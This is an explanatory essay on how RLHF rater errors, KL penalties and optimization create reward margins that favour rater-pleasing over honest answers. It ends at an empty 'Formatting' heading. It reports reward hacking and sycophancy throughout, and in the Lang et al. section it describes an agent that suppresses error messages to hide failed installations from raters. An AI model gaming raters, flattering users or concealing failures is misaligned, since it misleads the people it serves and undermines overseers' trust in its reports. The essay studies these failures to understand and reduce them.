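# How rater error, KL penalties and optimization budget determine drift toward rater-pleasing

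## How ratings train a model, and what a reward margin is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when they can recognize a good answer but cannot write down what makes it good. The method became famous with ChatGPT, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of a longer series of training stages. Its weakness is that raters make mistakes, so an answer that appeals to them can receive a higher reward than a correct one. If the difference in reward is large enough, training will make the appealing answer common. How large it must be depends on a few quantities, most of which are part of the training procedure.

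### From comparisons to a trained policy

Suppose someone who has had a sore throat for two days asks a chatbot whether to take antibiotics. One answer is that they probably shouldn't, because most sore throats come from viruses, which antibiotics don't affect, though a throat swab could show whether theirs is bacterial. Another is that two days of soreness means a bacterial infection and a course of antibiotics will clear it up. The hedged answer is right, but many people would find the confident, wrong one more satisfying.

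The chatbot begins as a pretrained model, a network that has learned to continue text. Such a model may follow a question with more questions, so developers first fine-tune it on examples of questions with answers. The result is the starting policy, the model's distribution over answers before any training on ratings. If the starting policy gives the confident antibiotics answer one time in ten, that answer's starting share, p0, is 0.1.

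Raters, who can be people or models, then judge answers, and their judgments supply the training signal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, had people pick the best of four answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, had human raters rank four to nine answers.

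People cannot score every answer that a long training run produces, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Its training penalizes it for giving a low probability to the choice a rater made, without checking whether the rater was right. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that the reward model learns from human approval, not from a record of what was desirable, and that a policy can exploit the difference.

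In the last stage, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. The reward model normally gives the whole answer a single score, so a pleasant tone in the sore-throat answer can offset bad medical advice.

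Left alone, this process would push the policy wherever the reward model's scores were highest, including places where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. KL divergence measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second:

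KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt, and the natural logarithm makes its unit the nat. If the sore-throat question had only two possible answers, raising the probability of the confident one from 10 to 50 per cent would give a sum of about 0.51 nats, and raising it from 10 to 99 per cent would give about 2.22. The sum is larger when the answer starts out rarer, so raising it from 0.1 to 50 per cent would give 2.76.

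The penalty weight β is the reward subtracted per nat of KL divergence. A larger β keeps the model near its starting point, and a smaller one lets training move it further to increase reward. Lambert describes this trade-off in terms of a "KL budget". Typical values are small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, tried weights from 0.01 to 0.05 and used 0.05 for most runs. A weight of 0.0325 worked better with its largest reward models, which had 70 billion parameters, but lowering the weight did not help with smaller ones. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty for moving from a tenth to a half in the sore-throat case is less than 0.03 units of reward.

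Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model, and it leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The developer draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. When n is one, this is the same as sampling from the starting policy. As n grows, the confident antibiotics answer has more chances to be drawn and selected.

In addition to ratings, developers now train models on rewards from programs that check answers, which is possible in mathematics and much of coding. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some training recipes use both kinds of reward. In Lambert's account, the training of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, ends with a stage that combines checked problems with reward models for general preferences. But no program can check most of the medical advice given in chats. Lambert also describes preference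 training as largely a matter of style, and style is the easiest way to make a wrong answer look good.

### What the margin measures

An honest answer is correct to the best of the model's knowledge, whether or not the rater recognizes it as correct. A rater-pleasing answer has features that raise its rating whether or not it is correct, such as confidence or agreement with what the rater already thinks. It may also be true, but it causes problems when it differs from the honest answer, as in the antibiotics example. The reward margin, Δ, is the reward of the rater-pleasing answer minus the reward of the honest answer to the same prompt. If the reward model gives the confident, rater-pleasing answer 1.4 and the hedged, honest answer 0.9, then Δ is 0.5.

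Whether a margin of 0.5 is large depends on the scale of the scores, which varies widely between reward models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* normalized rewards so that the starting policy's answers had a mean of zero and a variance of one. On that scale, a margin of 0.5 is half a standard deviation of the starting policy's scores. Without such a convention, readers can't judge the size of a margin. They can't judge β either, since it sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL divergence.

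Whether a rating mistake creates a margin depends on whether it is random or systematic. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, which is unrelated to the content of the answers and so averages out over many judgments. A rater who regularly mistakes confidence for competence makes a systematic error, which recurs in the same direction for a recognizable kind of answer. Training can absorb a good deal of random error, but a reward model learns a systematic error as if it were a preference.

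Casper and colleagues include random noise in each rating in their formal sketch, but they warn that real mistakes can be correlated across annotators. They cite evidence that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when wrong, and that this can win them better feedback. Raters can also reward wrong behavior because they lack information. In one case the paper recounts, people rated a simulated robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between their viewpoint and the object instead of reaching for it. The raters could not tell the difference, and more raters looking at the same images would have made the same mistake.

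Experiments on excessive optimization often use a large reward model in place of human raters, because asking people about every answer would be too expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits this design to Gao and colleagues. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also uses it, with the large model labeling the comparisons and much smaller reward models learning from the labels. Training optimizes the small model's score, called the proxy reward. The large model's score, called the gold reward, is the standard for the experiment. Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. A falling gold reward shows that the proxy no longer matches the simulated rater's judgments. It cannot show that the rater was wrong about the sore throat, because a gold model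 that shared the rater's preference for confident answers would also score the bad advice highly.

### How large a gap to expect

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022), a post about AI takeover, gave the argument for why the size of the margin matters. It imagines a company that trains a very capable model on human feedback across many kinds of task, with only basic and obvious safety measures. When the raters are wrong and the model has better information, an answer that repeats their belief gets more reward than an honest one. In Cotra's example, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would get more reward for saying that the Sun orbits the Earth than for saying that the Earth orbits the Sun. In subtler cases, a model could put its effort into the parts of a job that raters can see, or cause slow and diffuse harms that people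 tend to underweight.

Cotra then considers the objection that training might settle on honesty anyway, because telling the truth may be simpler for a network than holding one set of beliefs and presenting another. She allows that this might decide the matter if the honest policy earned almost as much reward as its rival. But she expects it to earn "significantly less reward", because people have large blind spots and biases, and she doubts that greater simplicity could make up the difference. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the reward margin, since a mild bias of training toward honesty could outweigh a small margin but not a large one. Cotra gives examples but no measurement of the margin.

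One commenter answered that the gap depends on how people allocate rewards, and that with a clever allocation, truthful answers might score close to the best available. The commenter considers an idealized case in which a rater has well-calibrated beliefs and the truth is a random draw from them. If she scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability she gave it, an honest answer scores worse than her favourite guess whenever the truth is something she thought unlikely. She does better to judge a large batch of answers together and penalize any batch with a simple pattern that her beliefs make extremely improbable. A policy that always returned her favourite guess would then fail, because it would report every claim she held at 70 per cent as true, when she would expect about 30 per cent of them to be false.

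The commenter conceded that the real world is not a random draw from anyone's beliefs. Training only on questions whose answers the raters are very sure of would be more practical, but it would leave no training data on subjects where they are unsure.

Cotra agreed that the problem was not obviously impossible. She also suggested giving raters AI assistants, having models debate each other, building tools to counter bias, and asking different versions of the model the same question to check for consistency. She wrote that her claim of a big gap was about naive training. Better methods would shrink the gap, but a policy that is dishonest at least sometimes would probably still do better than one that never is. Even then, interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) or "a certain type of regularization" might lead training to favour honesty overall.

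Regularization here means adding a term to the training objective. The post's example is a penalty on how long a model takes to reach an answer, on the theory that lying takes longer. The KL penalty is also a regularizer, but it penalizes departures from the starting policy, so it protects honesty only to the extent that the starting policy was honest.

One remedy the post discusses is drawing raters from very different backgrounds so that their biases cancel. This should help with errors peculiar to one group, because in a mixed pool they behave much like random errors. But some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone, and no mix of raters would average out the errors they cause.

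After this exchange, the two sides largely agree. Both treat the margin as dependent on the rating method, and neither claims to have a method that removes it.

### Existence, size and timing

Three claims about rater-pleasing are easy to confuse: that a reward margin exists, that it is large enough for training to select the rater-pleasing answer, and that this will happen within a given amount of training. Cotra separates the first from the second in a footnote. She says training "incentivizes" a behaviour when the behaviour would earn more reward than the alternatives. She treats whether training would find it as a separate question, though she believes it would.

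Training favors rater-pleasing over honesty wherever the reward margin Δ is positive, and a single recognizable kind of prompt on which raters reliably err is enough to make it positive somewhere. Cotra argues that honesty ties with dishonesty only if the training data contain no situation in which a model could tell that dishonesty would earn more reward, and that even a tie gives the model no incentive to be honest. In the comments she goes further, suggesting that in basically every complex task a model could do "a little better" by being less than fully forthright.

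The effect of a reward margin depends on how it is spread across prompts, as well as on its average. The honest policy earns 0.02 less reward on average whether the margin is 0.02 on every prompt or 1 on every fiftieth prompt and zero on the rest. In the second case, though, a policy that can recognize those prompts has a strong incentive to please raters rather than answer honestly on the questions where raters are least reliable.

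Under a KL penalty, whether the margin Δ is large enough depends on β and p0, and an exact formula gives the best policy in terms of all three. Actual training may stop short of that optimum. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Cotra's post, pointed out that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, is a local search. It follows a nearly continuous path from where it starts and does not jump to the highest-scoring program. Cotra's post had already called it brittle to rely on such limits, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a very capable model yet too weak to find a strategy that consistently earns more reward. Her argument matters more for planned deception, which a capable model might work out, than for an ordinary case such as a confident tone, which requires no plan. The starting policy already produces a confident tone some of the time,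 so training only has to make it more frequent.

Timing depends on the number of samples and steps, and again on p0, because reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the policy gives. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts, according to Lambert. If a run sampled one answer per prompt, a kind of answer with a starting share of one in ten would appear about 3,100 times, giving training many chances to reinforce it. A kind with a starting share of one in a million would probably never appear, and its margin, however large, would have no effect unless training on other answers first made it more probable. More samples per prompt or more passes over the data make it more likely to appear. Once it does, a high reward makes it more likely to appear again.

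## How random and systematic rater errors enter the reward

Most reward models turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The formula ties the difference in reward between two answers to how often raters choose each one, so it also determines how rater errors change that difference.

### From choices to margins

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. If P is the probability of preferring the rater-pleasing answer to the honest one, then

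P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Solving for the margin gives

Δ = ln[P / (1 − P)]

which is the log-odds of the raters' preference. Raters who choose each answer half the time produce a margin of zero. The margin of 0.5 in the sore-throat example corresponds to raters choosing the confident answer about 62 per cent of the time. A margin of 1 corresponds to 73 per cent.

The formula gives rewards a natural scale, provided that developers don't rescale the scores afterwards. The margin measures how consistently raters choose an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. If 95 per cent of raters find a confident tone very slightly nicer and choose accordingly, the margin is 2.94. If 70 per cent choose it because they strongly prefer it, and the rest choose the other answer, the margin is 0.85.

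With enough comparisons, raters' choices completely determine the differences in reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why, drawing on earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in reward, because the logistic function can be inverted. These differences determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The guarantee assumes that raters choose according to what they value. If they make mistakes, the same procedure recovers the rewards that would best explain the mistaken choices.

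### Random errors shrink the margin

Suppose a rater clicks the wrong button on a fraction ε of comparisons, regardless of what the answers say. She can end up choosing the rater-pleasing answer by preferring it and clicking correctly, or by preferring the honest answer and misclicking. Adding the two probabilities gives

P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove the same relation for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The formula is easier to interpret as a distance from an even split:

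P′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

Misclicks pull every preference toward 50:50, but never past it if ε is below one half, so the margin keeps its sign. If raters prefer the rater-pleasing answer 70:30 and misclick on 20 per cent of comparisons, the labels show a preference of 62:38, and the margin falls from 0.85 to 0.49. Large margins shrink the most. Even unanimous raters would produce only an 80:20 split at that misclick rate, so no margin could exceed ln 4, or about 1.39.

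A smaller margin also takes more data to detect. Let t be the distance between P and one half. When the split is close to even, the observed share of choices in n comparisons has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). For t to be two standard errors, n has to be about 1/t², so a 60:40 preference takes about 100 comparisons to detect and a 51:49 preference about 10,000. Misclicks multiply t by 1 − 2ε, so they multiply the comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 2.8 when ε is 20 per cent and 25 when it is 40 per cent.

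Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, find matching behavior when the task is to learn a whole policy. They prove that the error of their method is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters in the policy. To keep this bound fixed as ε rises, n must grow by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². The proof covers a simple class of policies and assumes that the starting policy's answers are varied enough to learn from.

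Random error therefore does harm whenever data and training time are limited. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), randomly flipping 10 or 30 per cent of the labels slowed the growth of KL divergence during DPO training, as weaker margins should, so the policy moved less far from its starting point in one pass over the data. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the trained model performed much worse than one trained on the original labels.

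The random share of the error in real preference data is harder to establish. Liang and colleagues cite studies that put noise in such data at 20 to 40 per cent, whether the raters are people or language models. But they count both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise, and the range doesn't separate misclicks from shared biases. Their own analysis assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, which they call the standard assumption. They add that the two possible labels can have different error rates without any loss, because swapping the positions of the answers swaps the labels. That argument holds for labels that mean only "first" or "second", but it doesn't cover error rates that depend on what the answers say.

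### Two raters who are right equally often

On nine tenths of prompts, Rater A prefers the honest answer 90 per cent of the time. On the remaining tenth, which might be medical questions like the one about the sore throat, a confident answer impresses her, and she prefers the honest answer only 30 per cent of the time and the rater-pleasing one 70 per cent. Her overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, or 84 per cent. Rater B prefers the honest answer 84 per cent of the time on every prompt. A developer who compared the two raters' accuracy on questions with known answers would find no difference.

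| | Share of prompts | Honest : rater-pleasing | Margin Δ | Margin Δ with 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A, most prompts | 90% | 90:10 | −2.20 | −1.05 |
| Rater A, the rest | 10% | 30:70 | +0.85 | +0.49 |
| Rater B, all prompts | 100% | 84:16 | −1.66 | −0.87 |

Only Rater A's labels produce a positive margin, ln(7/3) (about 0.85), and only on a tenth of prompts. Rater B behaves like a perfect rater who misclicks 16 per cent of the time. Her mistakes weaken the reward for honesty but don't reverse it on any prompt, so a policy fully optimized against her labels would answer every prompt honestly.

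Collecting more of Rater A's labels would not help. Her tilt on the difficult tenth is 0.2, so about 25 comparisons of that kind, or about 250 in total, are enough to detect it. At that point the observed share has a standard error of about nine percentage points. With 100 times as many labels, the standard error falls below one point, but the share still settles at 70 per cent and the margin at 0.85, because Rater A prefers the wrong answer on these prompts.

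The problem doesn't show in the average margin. Rater A's labels favor the honest answer by an average of 1.89 across all prompts, compared with 1.66 for Rater B's, so Rater A is the better teacher by that measure.

Rater A's error matters only if the reward model can distinguish the prompts on which she makes it. A reward model that could not tell medical questions from the rest would fit one preference to all of them, 84:16 in favor of honesty, the same as Rater B's. A more capable reward model that could pick out the medical questions would learn the positive margin there. It would also predict new labels from Rater A more accurately. It would be right 88 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7), compared with 84 per cent for a reward model that always predicted the honest answer. Developers who chose between reward models by their accuracy on fresh comparisons would choose the one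 that had learned her error.

Corrections designed for random error can make systematic error worse. Chowdhury and colleagues adjust the training loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on unflipped labels. The adjustment needs the flip rate, which they treat as known in the theory and tune in practice. It would work well for Rater B. But if a developer measured Rater A's overall error rate, 16 per cent, and corrected her labels as if those errors were random, inverting the flip formula would turn her 70:30 preference for the rater-pleasing answer into about 79:21, raising the margin from 0.85 to 1.35. The correction is valid only if the majority preference is right and random errors have made it look weaker than it is.

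*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the two kinds of error in a setting where preferences depend on several features of the answers. Random label flips mainly shrink the learned preferences without changing their direction. Flips that depend on the features can also change the direction, so training puts the wrong relative weights on the features. In one set of tests with skewed features, the angle error of ordinary DPO rose from 0.28 at the lowest flip rate to 1.02 at the highest. With bell-shaped feature distributions, however, even feature-dependent flips did not change the direction.

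The same work tests a method for finding and reversing flipped labels. It recovered between 27 and 85 per cent of the flips, doing better when the correct choice was clearer, and almost all the labels it reversed were wrong. But no method can undo flips on close calls. A method of this kind can find a label that contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data. Rater A's preference for confident medical answers is itself a pattern in the data, so on those prompts the method would flag the 30 per cent of labels that she got right.

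### Do small errors do small damage?

Writers on AI risk disagree about how much rater errors matter. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their judgments also predicts their errors. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximized the rewards people assign would kill them.

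In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia, the more optimistic of the two characters, replies to this way of thinking by pointing out that neural networks can learn to classify images from extremely unreliable labels. She asks why biased human ratings shouldn't likewise cause a small loss of performance instead of everyone's death.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that added many randomly labeled images to sets of correctly labeled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 randomly labeled examples for each correctly labeled one still classified over 90 per cent of test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small photographs, accuracy stayed above 85 per cent with ten randomly labeled examples for each correctly labeled one.

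These ratios are less extreme than they sound because some random labels are correct by chance. If an image has one clean label and twenty random ones spread over ten digits, about two of the random labels will be correct. The correct digit then has about three of the 21 labels and each wrong digit has about two, so the correct digit is still the most common label. The random labels push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, as Rolnick and colleagues explain, while the small excess of correct ones adds up. In the limit of very large batches, noise weakens the training signal without changing its direction. More noise still increases the amount of clean data required. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten noisy ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

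Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors with a pattern. With twenty noisy labels for each clean one, they made some wrong digits more common than others, including the digits that networks most often confuse with the right one. Performance barely changed until the most common wrong label became about as frequent as the correct one. They conclude that networks can still learn the task if the correct label has a slight lead.

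When raters compare two answers, only one label is wrong, so they have to choose the correct one more than half the time. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) generalize this threshold to K classes in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If errors are spread evenly among the classes and the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K, suitable networks can approach the best possible accuracy as data grows. For two classes the threshold is one half, where random errors would make both labels equally likely.

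Rater B meets this condition on every prompt. Although 16 per cent of her labels are wrong, a good learner can always recover the right answer from them, so Simplicia's comparison fits her well. Rater A meets the condition on nine tenths of prompts but not on the rest, where 70 per cent of her labels are wrong. Nothing in the image experiments suggests that a network would recover the right answer there. Rolnick and colleagues let errors depend on the correct class but never on the individual image, and they say they are studying random errors, not adversarial ones. Their results are good evidence that random mistakes are tolerable, but they do not show how often human raters fail as Rater A does.

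Yudkowsky is right about what a good learner learns from Rater A. The reward model that best predicts her choices has also learned to predict her mistakes. But the damage isn't necessarily large. A policy fully optimized against her labels would still answer nine tenths of prompts honestly, which makes it more accurate than she is.

Suppose the starting share of rater-pleasing answers is 0.1 on every prompt. The starting policy is then also honest 90 per cent of the time, which makes that figure less reassuring. Full optimization against Rater A's labels would remove rater-pleasing answers from nine tenths of prompts and make every answer rater-pleasing on the remaining tenth. The average reward would rise by about 0.27, while the share of honest answers would stay at 90 per cent. Optimization would replace mistakes scattered across all subjects, most of which Rater A could catch, with mistakes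 concentrated where she usually can't. The same optimization against Rater B's labels would eliminate the mistakes.

Optimization also amplifies the error. Rater A chooses the rater-pleasing answer on seven in ten difficult prompts, but a policy that maximizes reward gives that answer on all ten, because even a slightly higher reward makes it the optimal choice. A KL penalty limits this effect.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* makes a similar argument in a dialogue where Eli Tyre questions John Wentworth about Yudkowsky's claim. Tyre grants that a reward model will be wrong in places and that a system trained on it will lose value there, but he asks why it should be catastrophic for the reward to be slightly off in a predictable direction. Wentworth objects to the word "bias" because it suggests that the ratings are nearly right, while he thinks they are far from what people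 want in many situations. He says a reward model can be approximate, but it has to be approximately right everywhere. He allows an exception for errors among outcomes that both the reward model and the true standard score very low, since optimization would be unlikely to lead to them.

Rater A's labels fail Wentworth's test even though they are right on average. The situation he has in mind is worse than this example, where each prompt offers only two answers and the worst outcome is that the policy gives the wrong one. Unlike an image classifier, which has no influence over the images it classifies, a language model writes its own answers, so training can find answers that no one considered when collecting the labels. Tyre describes the result as adverse selection, because training discourages the misleading answers that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss.

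Tyre doubts that this settles the matter. Training rewards a mixture of answers that look good and answers that are good, and he thinks the system might keep some concern for giving answers that are good. He also suggests that it may learn simple lessons, such as not harming people, before it has any detailed model of how raters behave. Wentworth expects the system to end up pursuing high ratings, because that earns more reward wherever looking good and being good differ. He also notes that Yudkowsky's claim covers only what happens if a system optimizes hard for human ratings, and leaves open whether training on human labels would produce such a system.

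The disagreement about catastrophe thus depends on claims about powerful optimizers that the two-rater example can't test. In ordinary cases, the example shows that the overall error rate is a poor guide to the damage. The damage depends on whether most ratings are wrong for some recognizable kinds of prompt, and on how much harm a wrong answer does there. Wrong answers on a tenth of prompts do much more harm if those prompts are about antibiotics than if they are about film recommendations.

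### When raters see only part of what happened

Rater A's error could come from poor judgment, but a rater with excellent judgment can make the same kind of error if she lacks information. Lang and colleagues study this case with a rater who sees an observation, such as a log file, instead of everything the system did. She forms a belief about what probably happened and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief, with the usual Bradley-Terry randomness in her choices.

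Standard RLHF interprets a rater's choices as if she had seen everything that happened. When she has seen only part of it, RLHF provably learns how good an outcome looks to her instead of how good it is, even with infinitely many comparisons. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. An outcome that looks better than it is receives too much reward, and the excess is called the overestimation error.

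In their main example, an AI agent has to install graphics software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log of the commands' output. The agent can run the installation normally, in which case a failure leaves an error message in the log. It can also skip the installation or run it with a command that suppresses error messages. Suppression doesn't change the log of a successful installation, but it removes the error message from a failed one. A rater who finds no message has to estimate how likely it is that the agent hid a failure and how likely that it never tried.

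The following invented numbers illustrate how this creates a reward margin. Suppose the rater values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5, and a hidden failure at −8. If she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a silent log conceals a failure, she values the silent log at −2. Hiding a failure then gets 3 units more reward than reporting it, although she would value it 3 units less if she knew. In general, the margin is 5 − 8p, where p is the probability she assigns to a silent log concealing a failure, so it is positive when p is below 0.625.

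Lang and colleagues calculate such a threshold for their own version of the example. When they trained agents on simulated feedback, the agents switched from hiding errors to installing the software openly exactly at the predicted point. The task was deliberately tiny, so the result confirms the mechanism but gives no estimate of how often it occurs in real systems.

A rater can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no output, but the agent can add a long log that the rater would rather not read. If she assumes that no output means the agent skipped the job, the agent earns more reward by producing the log. The researchers call this overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to correct the rater's underestimate of its performance. In the opposite case, deceptive inflation, the agent makes its performance look better by increasing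 the rater's overestimate. They prove, in their central theorem, that a policy that maximizes the learned reward but isn't truly best must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't maximize the learned reward.

As with the robotic hand, adding more raters would not help. The alternative is to model what the rater believes and correct for it. In four tests where standard RLHF led to the wrong action, this approach led to the right one in three and failed in a version of the hidden-error example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices depend only on an average of how she values the two cases. Many rewards fit that average, including some that strongly favor suppression, and no number of comparisons can rule them out.

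In principle, a rater could also correct for her limited view. If she knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly about what it had probably done, her feedback would lead to the right policy. The researchers consider this unrealistic. They also call their assumption about how raters choose optimistic, so they expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

### Errors in a finished reward model

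The averaging described so far happens while a reward model is learning from labels. Once trained, the model is a fixed function that always gives the same score to the same prompt and answer, so scoring an answer repeatedly doesn't reduce any error in its score.

Random mistakes in the labels can turn into fixed errors of this kind when data is scarce. Suppose raters have no preference between answers with bulleted lists and answers without them, and the reward model is trained on 25 comparisons between the two. Lists would win at least 15 of the 25 by luck about one time in five. A reward model that fitted those results closely would score lists at least 0.41 higher. Policy training would then reinforce lists on every prompt where one is possible, just as it would if raters preferred them. A reward model scores a great many features, so some are likely to end up with inflated scores, and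 choosing the highest-scoring answers tends to select for those features.

New labels can distinguish random rater errors from systematic ones. A second reward model, trained on new comparisons from the same raters, would probably not overrate lists by the same amount, so averaging the two models' scores would reduce the error. But two models trained on Rater A's comparisons would both score confident medical answers about 0.85 higher than honest ones. Exposing that mistake requires a rater who knows more about medicine, or a way to check the answers that doesn't depend on Rater A.

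## How large raters' systematic errors are

Rater A's 70:30 preference for confident medical answers was invented, but researchers have measured how far real raters lean toward agreement, confidence and tidy formatting. The log-odds formula converts some of their results into margins. The average margin for any one of these features is usually below Rater A's 0.85 for human raters, but can be more than twice 0.85 for AI judges.

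### Agreement with the user

Sycophantic answers are those that win approval by agreeing with the user or flattering them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for such answers in hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of people's choices between pairs of AI answers. They sampled 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that raters would choose an answer, with the other features held equal.

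No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50 to 56 per cent corresponds to a margin of 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, but assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis.

Raters also rewarded truthfulness. Effects in a logistic regression add on the log-odds scale, so a false answer that agrees with the user gains from agreeing and loses from being false, and the two may nearly cancel. But a false answer can have several attractive features at once. If it were more agreeable, more assertive, friendlier and more engaging, and each advantage added 0.2 to the log-odds, together they would add 0.8.

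This preference is systematic because it points the same way across thousands of comparisons. But as with Rater A, the average could hide a large margin on a few prompts, here the ones where users state a mistaken belief.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The remaining choices, which neither predicted, could reflect random error, personal taste or features that nobody listed.

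GPT-4, not the raters, decided which answers matched the user's beliefs. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize sycophancy research more generally for not evaluating how people perceive the answers, even though sycophancy is a matter of how people relate to each other.

### Persuasive wrong answers

To study mistaken beliefs directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white sugar. For each misconception, they prepared one answer that corrected it and explained why it was wrong, and a persuasive one that agreed with it. To produce each persuasive answer, they instructed a model to deceive, sampled 4,096 responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest. These answers therefore resemble the product of heavy optimization more than a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

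Five crowdworkers judged each pair without fact-checking tools, making 1,330 comparisons in total. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. The wrong answers did not necessarily flatter the crowdworkers, who may not have held the misconceptions themselves. People rating answers to their own mistaken claims may favor wrong answers that agree with them more often.

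The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For 95 per cent of misconceptions, it scored the persuasive wrong answer above a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", perhaps partly because a bare correction isn't very helpful. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the wrong answer, but for the hardest group of misconceptions it still scored the wrong answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

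Because a reward model's scores are fixed, the 45 per cent is the share of the hardest misconceptions for which the margin was positive. For the rest, the margin was zero or negative. The figure does not imply a slightly negative margin.

Sharma and colleagues then applied best-of-n to a model they had instructed to give deceptive answers. With 4,096 samples for each of the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected a false answer about 75 per cent of the time. A perfect selector, which chose a truthful answer whenever one was available, still selected a false one about 25 per cent of the time. Truthful answers were therefore available for about three quarters of these misconceptions, and the reward model selected a false answer in about two thirds of those cases.

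Results with an ordinary helpful model were mixed. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made it less likely to repeat a user's wrong suggestion or to accept a user's attribution of a famous poem to the wrong poet. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to accept such wrong attributions and to give feedback that matched the user's opinion of a text. The researchers left this difference between the two methods for future work. The share of rater-pleasing answers was already well above zero before reinforcement learning began.

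### Confidence and missed errors

Raters can't penalize errors they don't notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer in either a cautious, uncertain way or an authoritative, persuasive way. Crowdworkers then marked the answers they thought contained factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The figures below exclude answers in which the model refused the request.

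| Tone requested | Factual errors found by researchers | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% | 57% |
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% | 9% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about one in eleven of the errors in assertive answers. The researchers' figures come from roughly 60 answers for each tone, so each has a standard error of about five percentage points. The exact proportions are therefore uncertain, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most.

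This is a systematic error, because the chance of missing a mistake depends on the answer's tone. It can't be converted directly to a margin, since the crowdworkers were looking for errors, not choosing between answers. A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated with assertiveness ratings at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or better answers seemed more assertive.

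Even when raters notice an error, they may not penalize it much. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, the same researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

### Formatting

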